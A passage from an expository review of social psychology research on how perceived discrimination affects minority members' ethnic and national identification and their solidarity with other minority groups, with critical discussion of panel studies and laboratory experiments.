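Other panel studies find no effect of discrimination on later identification. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents' Acculturation Profiles of Identification* followed 1,016 minority students in Germany for three years and sorted them into profiles according to the groups they identified with. At the first wave, students who reported more discrimination were less likely to have a profile of medium or low ethnic identification than an "integrated" one (an odds ratio of 0.65). Discrimination therefore went with stronger ethnic identification at that point, as in many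 one-time surveys. But it did not predict which students later moved from one profile to another. A few broad profiles will miss small changes, but one would also expect this result if the correlation came from lasting differences between students.

### Identification with the wider society

The rejection-disidentification model proposes that perceived discrimination lowers people's identification with the wider society, usually the nation, and that this makes them more hostile to the majority. People can respond this way whether or not they also turn to their own group. In some studies, disidentification means actively rejecting an identity as a member of that society, beyond lacking attachment to it. For example, a Turkish-Dutch woman may make a point of not being Dutch, rather than simply not thinking of herself as Dutch very often.

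The idea draws on Verkuyten and Yildiz's 2007 study of Turkish-Dutch Muslims. Those who perceived more discrimination identified more strongly with their ethnic and religious groups and distanced themselves more from the Netherlands. Jasinskaja-Lahti, Liebkind and Solheim named the model in their 2009 eight-year follow-up of Russian and Estonian immigrants in Finland. Discrimination lowered the immigrants' identification with Finland but did not raise their ethnic identification. One explanation they offered was that the immigrants' ethnic identification was already so strong that it had little room to increase.

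Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues tested both models again in 2012 among Ingrian Finns, descendants of Finns who had settled in Russia between the 17th and the early 20th century. Finland let them immigrate because of their ancestry, and many expected to be accepted as Finns. But they mostly spoke Russian, and Finns often treated them as Russians. The researchers questioned 224 of them in Russia before they moved, 158 of them after 3 to 15 months in Finland, and 127 of them again a year or more later.

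In the cross-lagged analysis, discrimination at one wave did not significantly predict Finnish or Russian identification at the next, nor did identification significantly predict later discrimination. But after the move, people who perceived more discrimination identified less with Finland in the same wave (correlations of −0.37 and −0.34). A second analysis estimated how much each person changed from before migration to after it. Those who met more discrimination than they had expected tended to have a larger drop in Finnish identification (a correlation of −0.57 between the two changes).

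Rejection may affect national identification within weeks or months, which would reconcile these results. The two surveys in Finland were more than a year apart, so most of the effect would appear as a correlation within a wave, and a cross-lagged path would miss it. But correlated changes do not show which came first, and Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues acknowledge that they based the direction on theory. The change scores also compare answers to different questions. Before the move, participants answered questions about the discrimination they expected and their identification with Ingrian Finns. Afterward, they answered questions about the discrimination they had experienced and their sense of belonging to Finnish society. The average identification score fell from 4.37 to 3.28 on a five-point scale, but this drop may not reflect a change in identification, because someone can feel strongly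 Ingrian Finnish throughout and never feel part of Finnish society.

Russian identification had no relation to discrimination in any wave. Its average before the move was only 2.93 out of 5, which left plenty of room for it to increase, so the explanation offered in 2009 does not work here. The analysis of individual change did not produce a solution for Russian identification. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues thought this was probably because Russian identification changed independently of discrimination, but a sample as small as 127 can also cause such failures. By contrast, in a study they cite, young Jewish immigrants from Russia to Israel who experienced discrimination became alienated from Israel and felt closer to the Russian community there.

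Jasinskaja-Lahti, Celikkol and colleagues later added trust to the model in *When Psychological Contract Is Violated*. They compared integration to an unwritten contract, in which immigrants take part in a society that has promised them equality and respect. In their account, discrimination breaks that promise, so immigrants stop trusting the majority and stop identifying with the nation. They tested this in a one-time survey of Russian speakers in Estonia (482 people), Finland (254) and Norway (219). In all three countries, those who perceived more discrimination had more negative attitudes to the majority and were more willing to confront injustice against their group. Disidentification and distrust explained much of the hostility. But people who disidentified with the nation or distrusted the majority were less willing to confront injustice, a combination the researchers called "more passive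 but hostile".

This qualifies the results from New Zealand, where discrimination was associated with support for political rights partly through ethnic identification. Among the Russian speakers too, those who identified more strongly as Russians were more willing to act. But minority members who don't feel part of the nation may not think they have a claim on it, or may not trust the majority to respond. Discrimination can therefore encourage political action by strengthening ethnic identification and discourage it by weakening national identification.

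Weaker national identification could also lead people to identify more with a minority group. Fleischmann, Leszczensky and Pink (2019), in *Identity threat and identity multiplicity among minority youth*, tested how the two kinds of identification affect each other among students from immigrant families at nine German schools. They surveyed between 1,067 and 1,237 of these students in each of three waves, nine months apart, starting when the students were about 13. The students said how often German-origin youth insulted them, spoke badly of them or treated them unfairly because of their family's origin, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). They also rated their identification with Germany, their family's country of origin and their religion on five-point scales. The table gives the estimated difference in each measure nine months later for a one-point difference in an earlier measure.

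| Earlier measure | National identification later | Ethnic identification later | Religious identification later | Perceived discrimination later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived discrimination | −0.071 | −0.024 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| National identification | 0.658 | −0.041 | −0.063 | −0.009 |
| Ethnic identification | 0.002 | 0.761 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Religious identification | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.694 | 0.043 |

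Students who reported more discrimination identified less with Germany later, and identification with Germany did not predict later discrimination. This supports the rejection-disidentification model, including its causal order. The rejection-identification model received less support, because discrimination had no significant direct effect on ethnic or religious identification. The identification-attribution model also received little support, although the path from religious identification to later discrimination (0.043) was nearly significant.

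The connection between the models is an indirect path. Discrimination lowered identification with Germany, and students who identified less with Germany later identified more with their religion. The product of the two paths is:

−0.071 × −0.063 = 0.004

This indirect path just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.072), and its effect was very small. A student who reported discrimination "often" instead of "never" would be three points higher on the discrimination scale, but eighteen months later the indirect path would have raised her religious identification by only about 0.013 points out of 5. The path from national to religious identification appeared only among Christian and non-religious students. Fleischmann and colleagues suggested that Muslim students may already have identified with their religion too strongly for it to rise much.

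The results for ethnic identification depended on whether the researchers assumed, as in their main analysis, that each path was the same in both nine-month intervals. Without this assumption, students who identified less with Germany at the second wave identified more with their family's country of origin at the third, as the connection between the models would predict. But students who reported more discrimination at the second wave identified less with their family's country at the third, the reverse of what the rejection-identification model predicts, and the two effects cancelled out. Ethnic identification had averaged about 4.4 out of 5 at the start, so even a strong tendency to turn to one's own group would have been hard to detect.

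## Experiments that vary rejection and the chance to leave

Experiments can rule out upbringing and friendships as explanations, but only if researchers can change how much rejection people expect, which is difficult. An African American adult has had decades to form a view of racism, and reading a page of text is unlikely to change it much. People whose group has a less settled reputation may be easier to persuade.

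### Groups that people choose to join

*Rebels with a Cause* (Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues, 2001) reports studies of people with body piercings. In the first, which was correlational, participants who perceived more discrimination also tried harder to set pierced people apart from the mainstream, and stronger identification with the group accounted for the link. In the second, the researchers varied how much discrimination participants expected from the mainstream, and those led to expect more identified more strongly with other pierced people. Because the researchers controlled the expectation, the effect ran from expected discrimination to identification, as the rejection-identification model predicts.

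The model's assumption that participants were looking to other pierced people for acceptance is less certain. Pierced people chose their group, some of them probably to be different from everyone else. A woman who pierces her eyebrow to avoid looking conventional can take conventional people's disapproval as a sign that she succeeded.

In *'Who wants to silence us'?*, Nera, Jetten and colleagues (2022) studied whether discrimination strengthens group identity among people who believe conspiracy theories. Those who perceived more discrimination against conspiracy theorists identified much more strongly as conspiracy theorists. But when the researchers showed participants bogus opinion polls about how the public regards conspiracy theorists, identification did not change. An analysis that pooled the studies found moderate support for no effect. In the third study, the researchers instead described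 discrimination by people in power, which increased identification.

The result for people in power fits the rejection-identification model, which concerns rejection by a dominant group. It also has a simpler explanation. Many conspiracy theories hold that powerful people suppress the truth, so evidence that these people discriminate against believers suggests that the believers were right. The polls' lack of effect is harder to reconcile with the piercing experiment, where rejection by ordinary people was enough to increase identification. At the least, the correlation that Nera and colleagues found between perceived public discrimination and identification cannot be taken as a measure of the effect of such discrimination.

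### COVID-19 and Asian Americans

Asian Americans cannot leave their group as easily as people with body piercings can. In *Neither Asian nor American*, Nguyen, Wellman and Beam (2026) examined how discrimination during the COVID-19 pandemic affected Asian Americans' identification as Asian and as American. They expected discrimination to strengthen Asian identification, as in the rejection-identification model, and to weaken American identification, as in the rejection-disidentification model. All three of their studies used the same eight questions about discrimination since the pandemic began, such as whether people avoided the respondent in public. Ten items measured each identity, combining its importance to the respondent with feelings such as being glad to belong.

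The first study was an online survey of 113 people in May 2020, a little over half of them immigrants. Those who reported more discrimination were more anxious (a correlation of 0.34), more stressed (0.30) and in worse health (−0.35). They also identified less as American (−0.24), but no more or less as Asian (−0.01). People who identified less as American were also more stressed. Each extra point of perceived discrimination went with 1.30 more points of stress directly and another 0.27 through lower American identification, which added about a fifth to the direct harm. Earlier surveys had found that minority identification offset a similar share.

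With 113 people, the margin of error around −0.01 extends up to about 0.17, roughly the size of the path from discrimination to identification in several of those surveys. The first study alone is therefore weak evidence against the rejection-identification model.

The two experiments were larger. In July 2020, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 323 people and excluded 68 who failed checks of attention or of understanding of the article, leaving 255. Each participant read one of three invented news articles: one about racial discrimination against Asians because of COVID-19, one about the pandemic and health discrimination against Black people, and one about the pandemic and climate change. Participants then answered the questions about discrimination, well-being and identity. The last study, in January 2022, omitted the article about Black people and included only participants born in the United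 States, 235 of them after exclusions. The researchers also asked how strongly these participants identified with their specific ethnicity, such as Chinese or Korean, in case people turn to that rather than to the broad category "Asian".

The table shows the difference in American identification, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people one point apart in perceived discrimination. The survey's figure was converted from a correlation.

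| Study | Article | Difference in American identification |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 113 people | None | −0.16 |
| First experiment, 255 people | Discrimination against Asians | −0.54 |
| | Discrimination against Black people | −0.09 |
| | Climate change | −0.09 |
| Second experiment, 235 people | Discrimination against Asians | About −0.31 |
| | Climate change | 0.06 |

The published text has −0.45 instead of −0.31. This is probably a copying mistake, because the text has the same number, with the same margin of error, for perceived control over one's life, and the paper's other results imply a value of about −0.31.

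In both experiments, among people who had just read about discrimination against Asians, those who had experienced more discrimination identified less as American. There was no significant relation among those who read something else. The second experiment matters more because the result held in a sample without immigrants and because Nguyen and colleagues had registered this hypothesis beforehand. The plan they registered before the first experiment did not include it.

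They describe this as some causal evidence that discrimination affects well-being and identity. That claim is too strong, because they randomly assigned only the article, not how much discrimination participants had experienced. In the second experiment, the article about Asians did not significantly change American identification on average. If its average effect was zero, the slopes in the table imply that it lowered American identification by about half a point among people whose reported discrimination was one standard deviation above the average, and raised it by about half a point among people one standard deviation below it. Perhaps people who had experienced little discrimination felt luckier to be American after reading about others who had experienced it.

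Alternatively, the article may have changed participants' answers about discrimination, which they gave after reading it. Their average score did not differ significantly between conditions, but reading about anti-Asian racism might have affected people differently. Someone who already felt distant from the United States might have remembered more slights, while someone who felt at home might have decided that her own experiences were minor by comparison. That would produce the same pattern without anyone's identification changing. Asking about discrimination a week before the experiment would have avoided this problem.

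The experiments also fail to reproduce one of the survey's results. The survey found a negative relation with American identification, but people who read about climate change showed hardly any, even though the researchers had not reminded either group of discrimination. News coverage may have reminded people of it in May 2020, or the survey's correlation may have been partly due to chance, since the sample was small.

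Nguyen and colleagues conclude that discrimination did not affect Asian identification in any study. In the first experiment, however, the relation between discrimination and Asian identification depended on which article participants read (p = 0.044). The researchers set this result aside because their statistical model as a whole was not significant. Judging by the indirect effects they report for perceived control, the slope was about 0.2 among participants who read about discrimination against Asians and close to zero or slightly negative among the others, as the rejection-identification model would predict. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind for Asian or specific ethnic identification, so the earlier result may well be chance. Still, it is a reason to treat these studies as only weak evidence against rejection-identification.

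Asian identification averaged between 4.6 and 5.2 out of 7 in the three studies, so it had room to rise. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the content of the prejudice may matter. Americans often stereotype Asian Americans as permanent foreigners, and insults during the pandemic included telling them to go back to their own country, which denies that they are American. African Americans also face prejudice, but other Americans seldom doubt that they are American, so African Americans may not lose national identification in the same way.

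### A small chance of promotion

Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam (1990), in *Responding to Membership in a Disadvantaged Group*, examined how small a chance of promotion is enough to make members of a low-status group act for themselves. Participants started in a low-status group and took a test that they believed could earn them promotion to a high-status one. The experimenters told all of them that they had been rejected. They told some participants that the high-status group took anyone who did well enough, others that it had a quota for people from their group (only 2 percent in one condition), and the rest that it was closed to their group. Participants could accept the result, act on their own behalf (for instance, by asking for another test) or act collectively, including by calling on others in their group to protest.

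Only participants who believed that the high-status group was completely closed to them favoured disruptive collective protest. Even with the 2 percent quota, participants preferred to act individually. Those who thought they had nearly passed tended to act individually, while those who thought they had fallen well short tended to accept their position.

A 2 percent quota leaves nearly everyone where they were, so as a group they have almost as much to protest about as they would with no quota. But it gives each of them a reason to think that a better score would have been enough. Similarly, an employer who promotes one woman to the board may persuade other women to work on their own applications instead of complaining together. This is a problem for the rejection-identification model because discrimination outside the laboratory rarely excludes everyone. If a few exceptions keep people hoping,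 many who perceive discrimination may not conclude that only their own group will accept them.

However, the experiment measured what people wanted to do, and someone can apply for promotion while remaining strongly attached to the group she hopes to leave. A later experiment supports only part of the result. *Explaining inequality tolerance in the lab* (2023) had participants choose over several rounds between trying to move up individually, acting collectively against an income gap and doing nothing. In an analysis of about 440 people who had first been exposed to good prospects of moving up, those who faced a permeable boundary became more likely to try to move up individually but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, no less likely to act collectively. Most of the additional people who tried to move up would otherwise have done nothing.

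Most participants who could not leave their group in that experiment therefore took no action, even though the great majority in every condition thought the income gap was unfair. Tajfel and Turner's account allows for this if they thought the gap was stable and did not expect a protest to work.

### Legitimacy and earlier commitment

Branscombe and colleagues had limited their model to discrimination that its targets see as unfair. *Rebels without a cause* (Jetten, Schmitt and Branscombe, 2013) tested that limit in two experiments on people with piercings, varying how widespread and how legitimate discrimination against them appeared. When it appeared legitimate, people who thought it was widespread identified less with the group than people who thought it was rare. In the second experiment, those who thought it was widespread were also less outraged, liked a pierced victim of discrimination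 less, and were more willing to take out their piercings to pass as members of the majority.

When discrimination appeared illegitimate, commitment to the group was fairly high, and it made no difference whether the discrimination was widespread or rare. The rejection-identification model seems to predict a difference. If people turn to their group because they expect rejection everywhere, widespread unfair discrimination should raise identification more than rare unfair discrimination does. Perhaps any unfair treatment was enough to bring commitment near its maximum. The study is better evidence that seemingly justified rejection pushes people away from their group than that unjustified rejection draws them closer. Nguyen and colleagues correctly cite it as experimental support for an influence of discrimination on identification, but the discrimination in the study lowered identification.

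Ellemers, Wilke and van Knippenberg (1993), in *Effects of the Legitimacy of Low Group or Individual Status*, separated unfairness to a group from unfairness to a person. People identified more strongly with a low-status laboratory group when the group's position was undeserved than when their own placement in it was undeserved. For example, suppose a company pays its night staff less than its day staff for the same work. A night worker who thinks the pay rule is unfair shares a grievance with everyone on her shift. If she thinks the rule is fine but a clerical error put her on nights, she has a grievance against the company but no particular reason to feel close to the others on her shift.

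Many real cases combine the two. A highly qualified immigrant who cannot get work may think that employers treat all immigrants unfairly, or that they are wrong to treat him like less qualified immigrants. He will often get the same score on questionnaires about perceived discrimination either way, although only the first belief gives him a reason to unite with other immigrants.

How people respond also depends on how attached they already were to the group. In *Perceived Intragroup Variability as a Function of Group Status and Identification*, Doosje, Ellemers and Spears (1995) found that when a group compared badly with another, weak identifiers tended to emphasise how much its members differed, while strong identifiers saw the group as more uniform. Emphasising differences is a way for someone to leave a group in her own mind, because if its members vary a great deal, its poor reputation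 is weak evidence about her. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* cites similar research in which strong identifiers stayed committed to a group under threat.

Studies that report only averages can miss this effect. Suppose that rejection raises identification by 0.3 points among the half of a group who already cared about it and lowers it by 0.3 among the other half. The average will not change, and a researcher will conclude that rejection has no effect, even though it affected everyone. Such a split could explain the null results for Asian identification. Nguyen and colleagues could not have detected it, because they measured identification only after participants had read the articles.

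### Minutes in a laboratory and years outside it

Most members of a devalued group already know about discrimination before they read an article on it. In the second COVID-19 experiment, people who had read about discrimination against Asians reported only slightly more discrimination themselves than people who had read about climate change (3.45 against 3.22 on the seven-point scale), and the difference was not significant. The article probably made them think more about discrimination as they answered the identity questions. Self-categorization theory predicts that this would change their answers, but the change may be gone by the evening. So an effect like this one does not show that years of discrimination leave people less attached to their country.

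For the same reason, a null result is weak evidence that long exposure does nothing. If decades of racism have already raised a man's identification with his group, reading one more article about it can raise it little further, and the comparison group, who read about climate, have lived through those decades too. The experiment estimates only the effect of a small amount of added exposure. Researchers can learn more from groups whose treatment people are unsure about, as Jetten and colleagues did in 2001 with people who have piercings, but those results may not carry over to people whose group also includes their parents and children.

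People also give up much less when they leave a group in a laboratory. The participants in the experiment by Wright and colleagues had belonged to their low-status group for less than an afternoon and would have lost nothing by moving up. A Turkish-Dutch lawyer who wants the Dutch majority to accept her may have to change how she speaks, see less of her family and put up with being called a traitor. The laboratory results probably overstate how readily people abandon a group when they have a small chance of moving up, although the rewards for leaving are also greater outside the laboratory.

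The effect of being able to leave a group can change even within a single session. In *Explaining inequality tolerance in the lab*, the permeable boundary made individual mobility more popular, but only gradually and after the fifth round. If the researchers had stopped after one decision, as most experiments of this kind do, they would have found no effect from the chance to leave.

Participants who read an article alone also cannot discuss it. Greijdanus, Postmes and colleagues (2015), in *Steeling Ourselves*, had members of stigmatized groups either talk with each other or think alone, and told some of them to expect a face-to-face meeting with the other group. Groups that expected the meeting talked more about hostility between the two sides, and this talk increased their identification with their own side. The experiment varied the prospect of contact, not rejection. But if people come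 to identify with their group largely by discussing how others treat it, experiments on solitary readers leave out much of the process, and the null results for Asian identification are less surprising.

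## Whether shared discrimination brings different groups together

The rejection-identification model is about attachment to one's own group. The idea that discrimination makes people side with other groups who suffer it too is a separate claim. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1954 that some victims of prejudice would treat other people as badly as they had been treated, and some would decide to stand with their fellow victims.

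A Korean American who faces hostility may come to feel more Korean without feeling closer to Black Americans, or may come to sympathise with Black Americans without feeling more Korean. The two effects are the same only when people are rejected for belonging to a category that already contains several groups. Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe surveyed international students from 32 countries, so those who identified more with international students were also moving closer to people from the other 31.

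### Reminders of racism

Social identity theory suggests that discrimination may divide the groups it targets. If people want their group to compare well with others, an insult to it gives them a motive to look down on another group, not necessarily the one that insulted them. In a 2002 experiment by Cadinu and Reggiori, clinical psychologists read that medical doctors had a poor opinion of their profession. They then rated social workers, who had lower status, as less professional, but did not rate doctors any lower.

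The common ingroup identity model predicts that shared discrimination can bring different groups together. In this model, bias falls when members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, and discrimination might lead them to do so by reminding them that they all belong to a disadvantaged minority.

In *Coalition or Derogation*, Craig and Richeson (2012) tested the two predictions with four small experiments on Asian Americans and Latinos. In three, participants read newspaper articles, the last of which described either widespread discrimination against their own group or research on left-handedness. In the other, they saw a bar chart of what Americans supposedly associate with Asian Americans. For half the participants, the chart included prejudice and negative stereotypes. None of the descriptions of discrimination mentioned Black Americans. The researchers then measured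 bias against Black Americans, either with a questionnaire or with a sorting task that records how quickly people pair Black faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which for the questionnaires are calculated from the published averages.

| Participants | Rise in perceived similarity to Black Americans | Measure of bias | Fall in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
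| 32 Asian American women | 0.73 | Questionnaire | 0.43 |
| 36 Asian Americans | 0.84 | Sorting task, Black and White faces | 0.84 |
| 27 Asian Americans | Not measured | Sorting task, Black and Asian faces | 0.83 |
| 25 Latinos | 0.99 | Questionnaire | 0.86 |

The second experiment used a task that compared Black faces with White ones, which would show less bias if people had become more hostile to White people, even if they felt the same about Black people. The third experiment used Asian faces as the comparison instead, and the effect was about the same size.

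All four reductions in bias were statistically significant, though the first was significant only after Craig and Richeson adjusted for answers that participants had given several weeks earlier. Experiments this small would not usually all find an effect. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of 32 people would detect it only about 30% of the time. Either the true effect is very large, or the researchers were lucky, or other results went unpublished. Adjusting for earlier answers would have made the two questionnaire experiments somewhat more sensitive, but the effect sizes in the table are probably too high.

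The researchers also excluded one participant from the first experiment and two from the last because the article on discrimination had not persuaded them. Only people who read that article could be excluded for this reason, and those who doubted it were probably the least likely to respond to it. In the last experiment, just 11 people remained in the group that read about discrimination, so excluding two could have affected the results a good deal.

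In the last experiment, Latinos who read about discrimination rated Black people as warmer than the control group did, by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but they also rated other Latinos as warmer by 0.84 and White people by 0.78. Craig and Richeson note that the difference for White people was not significant, and rightly take this as evidence that participants were not simply reacting against White people. But the three differences are so similar that participants who read about discrimination may just have rated every group more generously, in which case their warmth towards Black people has little to do with solidarity. The competence ratings fit the theory slightly better, with differences of 1.10 for Black people, 0.85 for Latinos and 0.64 for White people.

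Craig and Richeson also analyzed two national surveys and found much weaker relations. In the first, which included 756 Black and 757 Latino respondents, people who thought their own group faced discrimination also tended to think the other group did, but discrimination had little relation to how close they felt to the other group. Black respondents who had personally faced more discrimination felt slightly closer to Latinos (a correlation of 0.13 after controlling for age, education and other characteristics), while their beliefs about discrimination against Black people as a whole were unrelated to closeness (0.02). Among Latinos, neither kind of discrimination was related to closeness to Black people.

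In the second survey, Latinos who had been treated unfairly gave the main reason for it. Those who named ethnicity, national origin or skin colour were more likely than those who named gender, age or something else to say that Latinos' success depends on African Americans also doing well. The correlation was 0.06 with controls, which is statistically significant in a sample of about 2,000 but accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in answers.

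The experiments therefore suggest that a reminder of discrimination can briefly make another minority seem closer, but they are weaker evidence that a life of discrimination builds solidarity. They also suggest that such a reminder can make another minority seem closer without strengthening people's identification with their own group. Nguyen, Wellman and Beam's articles about anti-Asian discrimination did not change Asian Americans' average identification as Asian, in samples several times larger, whereas similar articles made Craig and Richeson's participants see more in common with Black Americans. However, no one measured both outcomes in the same people, so the difference could also come from the pandemic or from chance.

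### Reminders of sexism

The same laboratory soon reported the opposite result for a different pair of groups. In three studies, Craig, DeHart and colleagues (2012), in *Do unto others as others have done unto you*, reminded some White women of sexism and found that they showed more bias in favour of White people over Black and Latino people than women who were not reminded. The difference appeared in self-reports in two studies and in a measure of automatic bias in one. A later study that repeated the comparison, described below, estimated the effect at 0.39 standard deviations.

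The wording of the reminders is unlikely to explain the difference. Women read *Sexism Is Alive*, an invented news story by Craig, DeHart and colleagues (2012) which claims, for example, that at least 75 percent of men hold sexist attitudes. Latinos in the other project read *Racial Bias Is Alive*, by Craig and Richeson (2012). Both stories carry the byline of the same fictitious reporter and describe a survey of 5,000 students and 5,000 alumni who reported widespread discrimination.

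Craig and Richeson proposed that the result depends on whether society devalues the two groups on the same dimension. Asian Americans and Black Americans both face discrimination because of race, and the familiar category "racial minorities" includes both. A White woman who reads an article about sexism has no equally familiar category that includes her and a Black man, so she sees the article only as an insult to women. She then responds as the psychologists in Cadinu and Reggiori's experiment did.

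Craig and Richeson's next study, from 2014, fits this proposal. Pacific Standard's *Standing Up for My Group by Kicking Yours* reports that it combined two large surveys with a laboratory experiment. In the surveys, African Americans, Asian Americans and Latinos who thought their ethnic group suffered discrimination were less likely to support gay equality. In the experiment, straight Black and Latino participants who read about racism against their own group expressed more negative attitudes to gay men and lesbians than a control group. Craig and Richeson suggested that hurtful personal experiences may promote sympathy better than a belief that society wrongs one's whole race. This matches the small correlation among Black respondents in the earlier survey.

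But these studies changed two things at once. The White women were rating people whom society devalues for their race rather than their gender, and they also belonged to the dominant racial group. Straight people rating gay people are in a similar position, but Asian Americans rating Black Americans are not, because neither group is racially dominant. So the results might mean that threatened people turn to whatever privileged identity they have. For example, a woman who has just read that men look down on her can still take comfort in being White. Reminding Black women of sexism and then asking them about Latinos would separate the two explanations, because gender and race are different dimensions but Black women have no racial privilege to draw on.

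Self-categorization theory offers a third explanation for the 2014 result. An article about racism leads a Black reader to think of himself as Black, and he may then answer as he believes Black people generally would. If he thinks most of them disapprove of homosexuality, his answers will become less favourable to gay people even if the article did not threaten his self-esteem.

It is also not always obvious which groups share a dimension. In a Dutch study from 2014, people of Turkish and Moroccan origin had more positive attitudes to each other than to people of Surinamese or Antillean origin. All four groups are ethnic minorities, but the first two are mostly Muslim. A researcher who knew only that ethnicity was the shared dimension would not have predicted the difference. The rule is more useful if "the same dimension" means a category that people already use for both groups. If no such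 category exists, others may be able to create one.

### Pointing out the similarity

Cortland, Craig and colleagues (2017), in *Solidarity Through Shared Disadvantage*, reasoned that if groups on the same dimension, such as race, draw together because they seem similar, then making people notice a similarity should also bring groups together across dimensions. Four of their five experiments concerned racial minorities' attitudes to gay people, and all the participants in those four were straight or nearly so.

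In the first experiment, 47 Black participants answered questions about same-sex marriage after reading either that the issue was "exactly like what happened to Black Americans during the Civil Rights Movement" or that it was a gay rights issue. Support averaged 5.74 out of 7 among those who read the civil rights comparison and 4.82 among the others, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 35 participants, changed only a label, so that people read about either "a civil rights issue" or "a gay rights issue". The effect was about twice as large, at 1.12 standard deviations.

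Most of the increase came from the control groups. People who read about a gay rights issue averaged 4.82 in one experiment and 4.13 in the other, although the wording was almost the same. Variation of that kind is normal in groups of about 20, so neither estimate is precise. The phrase "civil rights" may also make any cause sound better. The experiments had no White participants for comparison, so we can't tell whether the label worked because it reminded Black people of their own history.

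The next two experiments tested what happens when people feel their group is under attack, which the previous two had not done because their materials said little about racism. In one, 63 Asian Americans read either an article about lupus, which is more common among Asian Americans, or one of two articles about the old bans on marriage between White people and people of other races. One marriage article compared the bans with the ban on same-sex marriage. The other made no comparison but mentioned that opponents had called interracial marriages "immoral" and "unnatural", words also used against same-sex marriage. Both marriage articles improved attitudes to gay men and lesbians by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, but only one of the four comparisons was significant.

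The other experiment was the largest of the four, with 102 Asian Americans. The article described discrimination against racial minorities in jobs, housing and marriage, and said that supporters of this discrimination defended it as religious liberty. At the time of the experiment, people were using the same argument to justify refusing service to gay customers. Compared with those who read about lupus, participants who read this article felt more similar to gay people (by 0.43 standard deviations), had more positive attitudes to gay men (0.50) and lesbians (0.48), and supported gay rights more (0.41).

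These results contrast sharply with those of the 2014 study, even though members of a racial minority read about racism in both cases. The results of the 2017 experiment are fragile, because they were significant only after Cortland and colleagues removed four people with extreme answers. With those people included, the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.09. Neither experiment on Asian Americans had a group that read about racism without any parallel to gay people's experience, so the evidence that the parallel made the difference comes from comparing studies with different participants and materials.

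Perceived similarity statistically explained much of the effect on attitudes, as Cortland and colleagues had predicted. But the analysis worked just as well in reverse, with more positive attitudes explaining why people felt more similar. They acknowledged this and designed their last experiment to control how readily people looked for similarities.

### One reminder under two framings

The participants in that experiment were 188 White women at Ohio State University. In what they thought was an unrelated task, some first listed three ways in which two pictured landscapes were similar, and others listed three features of a single landscape. Each woman then read an article about either sexism or left-handedness and rated her agreement with ten statements critical of Black Americans, such as the claim that many Black people's problems come from a lack of self-respect. The table gives the average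 agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| First task | Read about left-handedness | Read about sexism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a landscape | 3.21 | 3.63 | +0.42 |
| Finding similarities between landscapes | 3.44 | 3.12 | −0.32 |

Among women who had only described landscapes, the article about sexism increased bias against Black Americans by 0.42 points (p = 0.045), as in the earlier studies of White women. Among those who had practised looking for similarities, women who read the same article showed 0.32 points less bias than women who read about left-handedness. The two effects differ by:

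−0.32 − 0.42 = −0.74

This difference was significant (p = 0.020), so the first task seems to have changed how women responded to the article. But the reduction of 0.32 was not significant on its own (p = 0.175). It was also partly due to a high score among women who looked for similarities and read about left-handedness, who for no obvious reason scored 0.23 points higher than those who described landscapes and read the same article. If the landscape group's score of 3.21 is taken as the normal level of bias instead, women who looked for similarities and then read about sexism were only 0.09 points below it. The reminder of sexism clearly divided the two groups under the first framing but not under the second, where it is uncertain whether it brought them together.

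Cortland and colleagues similarly described the result as protection against bias rather than a reversal of attitudes. They suggested that a task about landscapes may be too indirect to produce real warmth, because it leaves each woman to find the connection between sexism and racism for herself. But the indirectness also helps, because participants were unlikely to guess what the researchers wanted, while people who read that gay marriage is exactly like the civil rights movement can guess more easily. Psychologists have often failed to reproduce the effects of such incidental tasks, and this effect needs to be replicated in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

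Discrimination may be just one of the things that can bring minorities together by making them see themselves as one group. Bu (2026), in *Superordinate Identities and Minority Solidarity*, points out that reminders of shared values, or of shared contributions to American culture, have also increased solidarity between minorities. Bu adds that the earlier experiments never checked whether participants had come to identify with a shared group. In Bu's panel data, minority members who identified more as people of color supported policies that benefit minorities more, but earlier identification did not reliably predict later support.

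### Who has suffered more

Comparing two groups' suffering can also start an argument about which is worse. In *When Suffering Begets Suffering*, Noor, Shnabel and colleagues (2012) use the term competitive victimhood for when groups in violent conflict try to establish that they have suffered more than their adversaries. They attribute it to groups' general tendency to compete and to the deep sense of victimization that violence causes, and argue that it escalates conflicts and makes peace harder to reach. One obstacle is that people tend to think of victims and perpetrators as different people, so admitting that the other side is a victim can feel like admitting to being the perpetrator.

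The psychologist Johanna Vollhardt distinguishes exclusive victim consciousness, the belief that one's own group suffered in a unique way, from inclusive victim consciousness, the belief that other groups have suffered in similar ways. Cortland and colleagues' articles can be seen as attempts to produce inclusive victim consciousness in a few minutes.

People with an inclusive victim consciousness can still compete over whose group suffered more. A man whose grandparents survived a famine may accept that a neighbouring people also starved and still insist that his own people's famine was worse. He may even resent the comparison if he takes it to mean that his people's deaths were nothing special. Black Americans could feel a similar resentment when a researcher tells them that another group's struggle is exactly like theirs. Cortland and colleagues found no sign of this, since the article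 that spelled out the parallel between the marriage bans worked about as well as the one that only hinted at it. But with about 20 people per condition, they could have detected only a large difference.

Research on competitive victimhood mostly covers groups that have killed each other's members, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Black and gay Americans have no such history, so Noor and colleagues' account doesn't contradict Cortland and colleagues' results. Minorities that have never fought may still compete over victimhood to some extent. According to In-Mind's *The victim wars*, this competition is especially likely where material and social resources are scarce. Minorities often want the same limited things, such as public housing or a politician's attention.

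In those conditions, similarity may worsen relations between groups. Two immigrant groups with the same problems are likely to apply for the same flats and jobs, and the more alike they are, the more directly they compete. Craig and Richeson raised this possibility, citing evidence that members of low-status groups become more negative towards another such group when it seems to be getting ahead. They also thought competition might explain why Latinos who had faced discrimination felt no closer to Black people in their first survey. The survey's organisers had deliberately recruited more heavily in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where Latinos may see their Black neighbours as rivals, or as the people who discriminate against them.

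## The common ingroup identity model and its limits

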